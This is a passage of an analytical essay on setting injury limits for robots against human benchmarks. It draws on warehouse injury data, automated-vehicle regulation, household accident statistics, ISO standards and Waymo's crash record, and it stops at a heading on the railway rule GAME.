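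In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and traced at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. The sample covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, and severe injuries included those that required days off work, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

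If half the injuries in a warehouse were severe to begin with, these changes would raise the total number of injuries by about 19%. The total would fall only if more than about two thirds were severe to begin with. Whether the robots improved safety therefore depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one.

A simpler comparison of Amazon warehouses gave much worse results. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reported that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was over 50% higher at warehouses with robots than at those without. The raw rates can't separate the effect of robots from other differences between the warehouses, such as how busy they are, and "serious" may cover more injuries than "severe" does in Burtch and colleagues' later study. That study is probably the better guide to what the robots changed,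 but its findings on minor injuries aren't reassuring.

A worker can strain a wrist keeping up with a robot without touching it, and an operator who counted only collisions would leave that injury out of R. The safest way to measure the total balance is to count every injury in the building before and after the robots arrive. The like-for-like target needs a separate count of the people the robots strike, crush or trip.

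### Whether bystanders should pay for other people's safety

The fleet that injures 40 people a year spares its former pickers 88 injuries, but it causes about 31 more injuries to other people than the pickers did. Bystanders bear this added harm for someone else's benefit. A picker earns a wage for taking the risk and may be able to refuse a lift that looks unsafe, while a truck driver waiting at the loading bay gets nothing from the robots and has no say in how they move. The warehouse company, which chose to install the robots, may also save money.

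One reply is that the workers the robots would spare from injury matter too. Enforcing the like-for-like target would keep this fleet out of the warehouse, and about 57 more people a year would get hurt as a result. Nobody can identify these people or the bystanders in advance. The argument that pickers accept their risk is also weak in a town where the warehouse is the main employer.

The objection is much weaker if the two groups overlap. If the former pickers stay on to restock shelves beside the robots, the people who face the new risk are the same ones who escaped the old one. If they lose their jobs, it is doubtful that even they benefit. Gihleb and colleagues found that the same increase in robot exposure that reduced injuries also raised drug- and alcohol-related deaths by 10.5% in the US, and the equation doesn't count these deaths. They found no significant effect on mental health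 in Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses.

The objection is strongest for outsiders such as the truck driver, who never did the picking and so gain nothing when it gets safer. An operator could respond by applying the total balance to its own staff and the like-for-like target to everyone else. It would then need to know how often its human pickers used to injure outsiders, which US employers' injury logs don't show because they cover only workers.

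## Which people the robot is compared with

The rate at which human pickers injure people depends on which pickers the operator counts. A new hire on a fourth consecutive night shift poses a different risk from a rested colleague with ten years' experience in the same job, and the usual average includes both. The choice of pickers could change the example fleet's allowance about tenfold.

### From the average worker to the safest warehouse

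Narrowing the comparison group from all private-sector workers to warehouse staff doubles the fleet's allowance, from 44 injuries a year to 88. But the warehousing rate covers managers and clerks as well as pickers. If office staff worked a fifth of the hours (a share invented for illustration) and had the finance industry's rate of 0.3, everyone else would have a rate of about 5.4, which would allow the fleet 108 injuries a year.

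Injury and illness rates also vary with the number of people who work at a site, ranging from 2.8 to 5.6 in transportation and warehousing in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025).

New workers get hurt more often. The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system's message about injury risks and new workers* (2019) reaffirms the Canadian institute's earlier estimate that people in their first month are three times as likely to have an injury that makes them miss work as people with over a year in the job. The review itself found weaker evidence for the first year as a whole. Four of six good studies found more acute injuries among new workers, while the evidence on strains and similar disorders was inconclusive.

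*Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) followed 58,271 male manual workers in Italy. Injuries that kept them off work for more than three days fell from 10.2 per 100 person-years in the first six months of a job to 7.2 after two years. After adjustment for industry, firm size and earlier experience, the extra risk in the first six months was 41% for workers under 30 and 22% for those over 40. These results are compatible with the Canadian ones, because a risk that is three times normal in the first month and 1.1 times normal for the next five averages about 1.4 times normal over the six months.

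It is unclear why new workers get hurt more. They may lack skill, or they may get the more hazardous jobs. If the jobs are the reason, the injury rate of experienced workers would be too strict a benchmark for a robot that takes over those jobs.

Fatigue probably has a smaller effect. *Updating the "Risk Index"*, which pooled 29 studies, found that injury risk was 36% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and 34% higher on shifts longer than 12 hours. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, found a 24% increase for days longer than 12 hours and no clear increase for days longer than eight hours. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

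*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries among hospital employees* compared each injured person's schedule on the day of the injury with the same person's schedule at another time. This removes any difference between people who work nights and people who don't. The odds of injury didn't rise during night shifts, but they were 33% higher on shifts that followed a night shift.

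The safest employers are a much stricter benchmark than experienced or rested workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incidence rates of days away from work cases of nonfatal occupational injuries*, private workplaces with at least 1,000 staff averaged 0.9 days-away cases per 100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2015. Half of them had a rate of 0.4 or less, and a quarter had 0.1 or less. A workplace with a rate of 0.8 would therefore have been below the average but at twice the median.

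| Reference group | Injuries per 100 FTE | Fleet's allowance per year |
|---|---|---|
| All private-sector workers | 2.2 | 44 |
| Everyone in warehousing | 4.4 | 88 |
| Warehouse workers outside the office | 5.4 | 108 |
| Warehouse workers with over two years in the job | 3.7 | 73 |
| The same workers, on day shifts only | 3.4 | 67 |
| Safest quarter of warehouses | 0.5 or less | 10 or fewer |

Only the first two rows are official rates. The row for experienced workers assumes they are 17% safer than average, as in the Italian data. That gap is probably too wide for a settled workforce, because Bena and colleagues included only people who had started a job within the past six years. The row for day shifts assumes that a quarter of the hours are at night and carry 36% more risk. The last row is probably too strict, because it assumes that warehouses vary as much as large workplaces in general,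 which include banks as well as factories.

Annual injury counts from small warehouses don't help identify the safest employers, because a workplace with ten full-time staff and an average rate of 0.8 days-away cases per 100 FTE would have a 92% chance of recording none in a given year.

All these studies count injuries that workers suffer. New or tired workers may well injure other people more often too, but a like-for-like target would need separate evidence of that.

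### How a robot can beat the average and be worse than most workers

Suppose 100 full-time pickers together have 4.4 injuries a year. Eighty are careful and experienced, and each has a 2% chance of injury in a year. The other twenty are new, tired or reckless, and each has a 14% chance. The smaller group has 2.8 of the 4.4 injuries, so a fifth of the pickers account for nearly two thirds of the injuries.

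A robot fleet with 3.3 injuries per 100 FTE would be 25% safer than the average picker, but its injury rate would be 65% higher than that of the 80 careful pickers of the 100. Over 4 million hours, the fleet would cause 66 injuries. The whole workforce would cause 88 in the same hours, and a workforce made up only of careful pickers would cause 40.

Whether the fleet improves safety depends on which workers' hours it replaces. If it replaces a cross-section of pickers, there are 22 fewer injuries a year, not counting any harm the pickers did to others. If the company keeps its newest and lowest-paid staff and replaces experienced pickers, there are 26 more.

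The two groups are hard to tell apart in a real injury log because even the riskier pickers would usually get through a year unhurt. An operator can't find the typical picker by sorting staff by injury count, and would have to compare groups of staff, for instance by time in the job or by shift.

### The careful driver in UN, EU and UK law

Regulators of automated cars have mostly compared them with a careful driver. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver under set conditions. Both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*).

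The EU regulation's definition refers to a careful driver, but its indicative limit on deaths comes from overall crash totals and so reflects an average driver. German law is inconsistent in another way. Nolte and colleagues point out that one passage allows the ordinary risk of local traffic, while another calls for test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and making the roads safer overall. The government published draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, in June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

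The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The draft adopts the competent and careful driver as a minimum. The government considers this stricter than the average driver standard, because the average includes drivers who are distracted or drunk.

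The careful and competent driver is harder to define. The draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but gives no crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A warehouse could similarly compare its robots with the pickers it trusts to train new staff.

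Some people suggested a numerical standard for automated vehicles, such as matching the safest few percent of drivers. The British government declined to set one, partly because it expects too few of these vehicles on the roads in the near future to produce statistically significant results. Crash statistics are also available only after a vehicle is in use, which is too late to help decide whether to approve it. Both problems apply to a new warehouse robot.

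### Simulated careful drivers

Comparing an automated car with a simulated human driver avoids the wait for statistics. Engineers replay a dangerous situation on a computer with the model driving, and if the model avoids the crash, the automated car should too. UN Regulation 157 includes two such models for judging which crashes are preventable.

When another car drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the first model allows 1.15 seconds for perceiving the risk and reacting. It then brakes hard, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger.

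Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in front of an American driver. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

The first model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times. The second model never crashed, and it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

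The test somewhat favored the human drivers because it included only crashes they had avoided. That bias is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were not especially careful, and two thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model falls short of a careful driver and the second seems overly careful. An automated car could match the first model and still be worse than ordinary people at avoiding this kind of crash.

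Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses as its benchmark a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real person always drives like that, so this benchmark is stricter than any average of human drivers. According to the British paper, an "ideal human driver" of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

A small timing error in such a model could wrongly class a warehouse robot's collision with a person as unpreventable. Suppose a modelled picker is pushing a cart at 1.5 metres per second when a colleague steps out 1.5 metres ahead. With the UN model's delay of 1.15 seconds, the cart would travel 1.7 metres before slowing, so the collision would count as unpreventable. If the delay were half a second shorter, the cart would have about half a metre left and could stop with moderate braking. A builder would need recordings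 of near misses in warehouses to know which delay is right.

### Matching tasks, places and hours

Any human benchmark can mislead if the people and the robots work under different conditions. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons could hide differences in drivers' experience, impairment and conditions. The draft British principles say that human data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

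For the example fleet, the operator should match at least the tasks, aisle layout, time of day and threshold for logging an injury. Each robot works as many hours as two full-time employees, so many of its hours will probably be in the evening or at night, when fewer people may be in the aisles. A robot could have a lower injury rate than day-shift pickers simply because it meets fewer people.

Giving robots the easy tasks can distort the comparison even more. Suppose half the picking involves light boxes and has 2 injuries per 100 FTE, while the other half involves awkward loads and has 6.8, for an average of 4.4. If robots take over the light boxes and cause 3 injuries per 100 FTE, their rate is 32% below the human average but 50% above the rate for the people who used to move those boxes. The remaining human pickers have a rate of 6.8, so updating the benchmark the following year would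 make the robots look even safer.

An operator can prevent this by recording the human injury rate for each task before the robots arrive. But human work also gets safer over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2.72 million injuries at private employers in 2016 and 2.30 million in 2025, a fall of about 1.8% a year. If warehouse injuries kept falling at that pace, people doing the fleet's work would have about 80 injuries a year after five years, down from 88. A fleet that caused 85 injuries a year would start out slightly safer than people and become slightly more dangerous in about two years. It is probably best to keep the original mix of tasks but lower the limit each year in line with injury rates at similar warehouses without robots.

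### The case for each reference group

The average injury rate for all workers is easy to look up and might suit a general-purpose robot that moves between industries. It suits a warehouse robot less well because it is half the warehousing rate, for reasons unrelated to picking. The warehousing rate is a better starting point, but a company can meet it more easily by putting robots in the safest jobs. The rate for people doing the same task avoids this problem. If it includes new and tired workers in their real proportions, it is the right benchmark for total injuries because it describes the people the robots replace.

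Experienced, rested workers are a better standard for harm to others. A truck driver at the loading bay can reasonably expect a robot to be as careful as a competent picker, not just safer than an average that includes exhausted people. But like other like-for-like targets, this standard could keep out a fleet that would have reduced injuries overall.

The safest employers show what a company could achieve without robots, through better training or layout. If a warehouse could halve its injuries that way, a robot fleet that cuts them by 25% is a poor reason to skip those improvements. But a law that required robots to match the safest quarter of employers would ban some robots that are safer than most human workforces.

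A simulated careful worker is most useful for judging single incidents and for testing before there are enough hours to estimate an injury rate. It can't replace the injury count, because a robot may respond well in every simulation and still get into dangerous situations more often than a person would.

Britain's two aims fit a warehouse well. The reference group for the total balance is the pickers the robots replace, and the reference group for the like-for-like target is experienced, rested pickers.

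## Household accident statistics and robots in the home

A warehouse company can calculate its injury rate because it logs injuries and its payroll records the hours worked. Housework is unpaid, so the hours usually go unrecorded, and households rarely log injuries such as burnt hands.

The people in a home also differ from those in a workplace. A warehouse company hires adults, trains them and can send home anyone too tired to drive a forklift. A home may contain a toddler, a visitor, a pet and an 87-year-old with a walking frame, none of them trained or supervised. ISO, the international standards organisation, draws the same distinction in a working draft on robot safety, noting that industrial robots work in places that restrict public access, while service robots may meet people of "any age or ability".

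Injury records for paid housework and care only partly fill the gap. The US employer survey excludes private households, so it misses cleaners whom families hire directly. It groups agency carers with hospital staff under health care and social assistance. The injury rate for that industry covers only employees, so it excludes a client whom a carer drops while helping them into the bath.

### Emergency visits and deaths at home

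The most detailed American figures come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which is run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods. A sample of hospitals reports every emergency visit associated with a consumer product and every poisoning of a child under five, and the CPSC uses these reports to estimate national totals. For 2024, 77 of the 100 hospitals in the sample reported, according to the CPSC.

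The National Safety Council uses a broader measure, estimating all injuries at home that led someone to seek medical advice. It also counts deaths by where they happened, whereas the CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* counts deaths that involved a product.

| What the figure counts | Source | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits involving stairs, ramps, landings or floors | CPSC | 3.10 million (2024) |
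| Emergency visits involving knives and cutlery | CPSC | 410,280 (2024) |
| Injuries at home that led to medical advice | National Safety Council | 30.2 million (2024) |
| Preventable deaths at home | National Safety Council | 107,800 (2024) |
| Deaths involving a consumer product | CPSC | About 59,100 a year (2021–2023) |

The American figures are the easiest to turn into a rate, because Britain ended its hospital survey of home accidents after 2002 and the EU's Injury Database covers only participating countries.

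As with deaths at work, some causes need to be excluded from the home death figures. Poisonings, largely drug overdoses, account for 58,300 of the 107,800 deaths at home, and falls for another 32,500. Assuming people spend 16 hours a day at home, the full total comes to about 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per person-hour, three times the rate at work. Without poisonings and falls, the rate is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁸, half the rate at work. A benchmark based on the full total would therefore allow robots to cause six times as many deaths per hour, mostly because it includes drug overdoses. Some falls belong in the benchmark, however, since a robot can knock someone over.

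The hospital figures also vary a lot from year to year. Visits involving small kitchen appliances rose 30% between 2023 and 2024, but CPSC figures for 2023 came from 96 hospitals, so part of the rise may reflect a change in the sample. The CPSC (2026) is making a bigger change by replacing NEISS with a new system, which it expects to be fully effective by the beginning of 2027. NEISS drew on roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments, had no hospitals in 14 states and was poor at detecting rare hazards. The new system should be better, but robot injuries in 2027 and human injuries in 2024 will come from different samples, which will make them harder to compare.

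### Injuries per hour of cooking

Cooking is a good task to try because injuries are common and a time-use survey measures the hours people spend on it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that people aged 15 and over spent an average of 0.71 hours a day preparing food and cleaning up in 2025. The CPSC publishes injury counts and rates per 100,000 people, and dividing the counts by the rates gives a population of about 278 million Americans of that age.

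hours of cooking = 278 million × 0.71 × 365 ≈ 72 billion a year

The simplest way to count kitchen injuries is to add up those involving products that people mainly use in a kitchen. The CPSC estimates that in 2024 there were 410,280 emergency visits for injuries involving knives and cutlery, 57,658 for ranges and ovens, and 71,972 for small kitchen appliances.

rate = 539,910 / 72 billion ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ emergency visits per hour

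That is one emergency visit per 133,000 hours of cooking. If people spent the example fleet's 4 million hours cooking, they would make about 30 emergency visits, compared with 88 recordable injuries for the same hours of warehouse work. This doesn't show that kitchens are safer than warehouses, because someone who slices a finger may see a family doctor or just use a bandage, while the warehouse figure includes back strains that never reach an emergency department.

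In a household of two adults who each cook for the average time, a cooking accident would send someone to hospital about once in 260 years. That is too rare for any household to judge a cooking robot's safety from its own experience, so buyers would have to rely on figures from the maker or a regulator.

The result depends heavily on which products count as cooking.

| Products included | Emergency visits, 2024 | In 4 million hours of cooking |
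|---|---|---|
| Ranges, ovens and small kitchen appliances | 129,630 | 7 |
| The same, plus knives and cutlery | 539,910 | 30 |
| The same, plus refrigerators, counters, cans, bottles and other containers | 1,024,085 | 57 |

The first row is surely too low, since cooks do cut themselves. The last is probably too high, because it includes injuries such as a child running into a counter, and because hospitals can record up to three products for one injury, which may then be counted more than once. Even the middle row may include knife cuts that happened while someone was opening a parcel. The survey also counts only a person's main activity, so it misses some of the time people spend cooking while doing something else, which makes the hourly rate look too high.

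Hospitals code the product involved in an injury, but usually not the cause. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* warns that the product "may or may not be the cause of the injury". A cook who slips on spilled oil could well be recorded under floors. If falls were spread evenly over waking hours, they would add about 7 visits to the 30, but nobody knows whether cooks fall more or less often than people doing other things.

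Researchers can recover some causes from the one- or two-line description that hospitals in the sample write for each case. *Infant burn injuries related to water heating for powdered infant formula preparation* used diagnosis codes and these descriptions to find the burns among 44,395 injuries to infants under 18 months between 2017 and 2019. A robot maker could do the same with kitchen injuries to separate cooks who hurt themselves from people hurt by someone else's cooking.

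The rate for cooking also can't stand in for housework in general. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities* gives 0.17 hours a day for laundry. Washers and dryers were involved in 21,056 emergency visits, or about 5 per 4 million hours, a sixth of the cooking figure. Folding shirts, which robots already do fairly well, must be safer still, so a folding robot that injured people as often as cooking does would be dangerous.

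### Injuries a robot causes, prevents or witnesses

Falls are the most common cause of household injuries, and they are often serious. About 23% of emergency visits involving stairs and floors ended in a hospital stay or death, compared with 4% for small kitchen appliances. Americans aged 85 and over made 6,237 stair and floor visits per 100,000 people in 2024, nearly 14 times the rate for people aged 25 to 34.

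If 1,000 robots were each placed in the home of one person aged 85 or over, these residents would make about 62 emergency visits a year involving stairs and floors at the national rate. If the residents were aged 25 to 34 instead, the figure would be about 5. A maker who simply counted injuries in homes with robots would conclude that the product was very dangerous for old people, even if the robots had caused none of the injuries.

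The robot could cause some of the 62, for example if a resident tripped over it, stepped back in surprise when it turned, or slipped on water it had spilled. It could also prevent falls by picking up a loose rug, or by fetching a pan from a high shelf so that the resident doesn't have to climb. Ladders and stools were involved in 274,767 emergency visits in 2024. A resident who faints in the bathroom would fall whether or not there was a robot in the hall.

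Suppose the robots prevent six of the falls and cause three. The total would drop from 62 to 59, but chance alone would typically move it by about eight from one year to the next. To detect this improvement, the maker would need many more homes, including similar ones without robots. Camera recordings would help to sort the falls by cause, but many families would reasonably refuse to let a company hold video of old people falling in their bathrooms.

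Young children can be hurt by chores that other people do. In 2024, emergency departments treated 9,062 children under five for injuries from ranges and ovens. Their injury rate per person was three and a half times that of adults aged 25 to 64, who do far more of the cooking.

Injuries to these children give a rough measure of harm to others. With small kitchen appliances included, children under five made 11,778 visits, or one per 6 million hours of cooking. That is 0.65 visits over the example fleet's 4 million hours, so a limit set the same way for small children would be about 46 times stricter than the overall figure of 30. The count leaves out older children, adults and many scalds from pans, so the true harm to others must be higher. However, it can also include injuries unrelated to cooking, such as a toddler bumping into a cold oven.

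Robots can also hurt children in ways that ovens can't. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. A swinging leg that would bruise an adult's thigh can hit a small child in the chest or head, so a rate measured among adults could badly understate the danger to children. Ulanoff wants robots kept away from people until they are "100% safe", but nothing in a kitchen meets that standard, and no amount of testing could show that a robot met it.

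Injury statistics for people don't count harm to pets, but the current ISO safety standard for personal care robots includes domestic animals where appropriate, in the same category as property (ISO, 2014). A failure-rate target for home robots could similarly cover harm to pets, such as stepping on a cat, in a separate category from injuries to people, since owners would want to know about it.

### Whether a resident's own mistakes are a fair benchmark

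Under US law, the CPSC's job is to protect the public from "unreasonable risk of injury", which is not defined as a number of injuries per hour. Regulators don't judge appliances by whether they injure people less often than people injure themselves.

People tolerate injuries from the normal use of kitchen knives more readily than they would tolerate injuries from a defect. Knives are involved in about 5.7 emergency visits per million hours of cooking, but nobody proposes to recall them, because the danger is obvious, the cook controls the blade, and a knife must be sharp to be useful. If one brand's blades snapped and injured someone once per million hours, this would add less than a fifth to the injuries that people already accept from knives, but the company would almost certainly have to withdraw the product.

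When a robot injures someone by making a wrong movement with a knife, the injury is more like one from a blade that snaps than one from a cook's slip, because the company trained the robot and sold it as able to chop vegetables, and the resident may have been in the next room. If the maker defended the injury by pointing out that people cut themselves too, it would be claiming an allowance for carelessness that no appliance maker gets.

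Someone whose hands shake may be far more likely than average to get burned while cooking, and a robot that halves that danger is worth having even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Product-safety rules based only on the robot's mistakes could keep it off the market. The resident's own risk of injury is therefore a fair benchmark for the robot's risk to the resident, if the maker publishes the rate and the buyer has a real choice. Even then, a careful cook could be worse off with the robot.

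Household accident rates aren't a fair benchmark for the risk to a child, a guest or a visiting nurse, who didn't choose the robot. The like-for-like target suits them better. This distinction may be harder to apply in a home than in a warehouse, because the same accident can involve both a resident who accepted the risk and someone who didn't, as when a robot spills boiling water on the resident and a grandchild.

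A robot's injury count should also include injuries from foreseeable misuse. BSI, Britain's standards body, says in its consumer guide that makers of personal care robots should assess each model's hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, mark the controls clearly, and supply a detailed manual. Home users have that manual instead of the training and supervision workers get, and makers know that many people won't read it.

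### Home robots and the revision of ISO 13482

So far there are few home robots other than vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but it describes the ones meant for tidying homes as prototypes. It quotes Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years but three years ago would have said "Probably not in my lifetime." ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one robot already helping a couple, but calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream".

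Injuries from even the projected number of humanoids would be hard to detect in hospital data. If all 82,000 cooked for an hour a day and injured people at the human rate, they would cause about 225 emergency visits a year. Each case recorded by NEISS in 2024 represented roughly 40 visits nationwide, so NEISS hospitals would record five or six of them. If the robots were twice as dangerous as human cooks, the difference might easily go unnoticed for a year or two.

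The main safety standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. A new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in both personal and commercial use and bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, but it was still in the approval phase in June 2026 and had not yet replaced the 2014 edition.

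In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision doesn't go far enough. Lee says it covers hazards, risk assessment and intended uses but has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise when a robot and a person react to each other. For example, a robot moves, the resident steps aside, and the robot has to respond to the resident's new position. Testing the robot alone would miss an accident that develops this way.

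The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, because ISO writes voluntary standards and governments decide whether to require them. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two manufacturers could both follow the standard and have no common way to show which robot is less likely to knock someone over. Counting injuries would help, since the count would include a resident who stumbled while stepping out of a robot's way, whether the robot or the resident moved first.

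Lee also objects that the people most affected have little say. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, but the groups writing the standard don't systematically include them. Someone has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal, and a robot tuned to healthy adults may misjudge a person who shuffles or stops halfway across a room. Companies are reportedly paying people around the world to record their chores as training data. Lee thinks these recordings capture the variety of real homes, but they probably capture frail people less well, because participants have to be able to do the chores.

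An average injury rate can hide a much higher rate among frail people. Suppose a robot causes 1 injury per 100,000 hours in the homes of healthy adults and 10 in the homes of frail people, who make up 5% of customers. Its average is 1.45, so it would meet a limit of 2 while injuring frail residents at five times the permitted rate. Targets for home robots should include separate limits for frail people and for young children, even though the maker will need far more hours of data to show that a robot meets each one.

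Humanoids are harder to stop safely because they must keep balancing to stay upright. Cutting the power stops a robot arm, but it may make a humanoid fall on someone nearby. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* describes work on a separate standard for actively balancing robots, which began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years. Novanta takes part in the working group, which covers industrial robots. In a factory, the people near a falling humanoid will usually be trained adults, but in a home it could fall on a child.

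## Positive risk balance and the railway rules GAME and MEM

A human injury rate can set a limit for a robot only if there is a rule for how the two must compare. Engineers who assess trains and automated cars have three such rules. Positive risk balance requires overall harm to fall. GAME, a French railway rule, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. MEM, a German railway rule, caps the risk of death that a new system may add to a person's life, regardless of the old system's record.

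### From an ethics commission to technical standards

Positive risk balance comes from the debate about self-driving cars. Germany's transport minister appointed a panel of independent experts in 2016, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which published its report the following June. According to a summary by the transport research centre iMOVE, one key finding was that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risk.

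Engineers then made this a criterion for approving vehicles. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes ISO 5083, then in development, as partly an attempt to base safety arguments on the commission's recommendations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a positive risk balance as a lower risk of injury and death than in a "state of the art human-driven vehicle". This definition is probably stricter than the commission's, because a new car with automatic braking should crash less often than the average car on the road.

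The same paper gives a way to estimate the machine's side of the balance:

risk = sum over all situations of (exposure × chance of a crash × severity)

Suppose the example fleet's robots pass a person in an aisle 10 million times a year, hit someone once in a million passes, and cause a recordable injury in half of those collisions. Aisle passes would then add five recordable injuries a year. The builder would repeat the calculation for handovers, dropped loads and everything else the robots do, then compare the total with the human total.

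The human total for the fleet is 88 injuries a year, or about 97 including the injuries pickers cause to colleagues who stay. A fleet that caused 87 injuries would pass, because the rule has no built-in margin. The rule also doesn't specify how to compare different harms. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that acceptance criteria can take the form of deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a general balance, which makes it hard to check a machine's remaining risk against them. A fleet with 30 fewer injuries than people but one more death has a positive balance only under some ways of weighing deaths against injuries.

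### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car makers also use an older criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, defines safety this way and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the idea to vehicles that work as designed but misjudge a situation. Robots that rely on machine learning are more likely to fail this way than through an electronic fault.

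Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that car makers usually apply this criterion one hazard at a time. They list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, and reduce any risk that is too high. ISO 26262 doesn't require them to add up the remaining risks.

A fleet can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the robots cause 40 injuries a year, two of them because an arm restarts too soon after a protective stop, and a cheap software change would prevent both. The balance is positive, but leaving the fault in place is hard to call reasonable. Another fleet might have 60 unrelated hazards that each cause two injuries a year. Each hazard could look tolerable by itself, but the total of 120 injuries is well above the human figure of 88.

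US car regulators have historically looked for specific defects and patterns of crashes, not a vehicle's net effect on safety. The careful-driver standard in UN and EU rules does not clearly separate these two approaches. German rules are stricter in places. One passage requires authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Nolte and colleagues observe that such wording, taken literally, would prohibit automated vehicles altogether.

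### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-tested case of a positive risk balance. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human figures exclude freeways.

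Waymo vehicles had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% lower. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower, at 0.01 per million miles compared with 0.21.

The second reduction is larger but is based on few crashes. The published figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals with an exact method for rare events, which gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for 3 crashes. If the human figure is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is therefore 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, about 182 against an expected 1,023 for human drivers, the interval is roughly 79% to 85%, so chance can't explain either reduction.

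The improvement varies a lot by type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

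Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this row includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

The rows for pedestrians and cyclists are the most relevant to robots. Part of the overall reduction could arise simply because a driverless car has no driver to injure, just as using a robot picker removes a human picker's risk of back strain, but this doesn't make pedestrians or cyclists safer. Waymo's record seems to pass the like-for-like test as well as the total balance, at least for these two groups.

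Some choices in the comparison favour Waymo. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that US officials estimate are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't get the police report in time, which could matter when the total is 3. To match police data, it excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle contributed to them. On the other hand, Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious crashes, so counting unreported ones would make its advantage larger.

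None of this comes close to reversing the result, but the result doesn't show that the cars are safer than people in general. The benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful one, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. There have also been far too few serious crashes to compare death rates.

In September 2026, Waymo noted that its vehicles also go through a separate safety review, with its own acceptance criteria, before deployment. A new warehouse robot would need a similar review.

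### GAME and what "globally" permits

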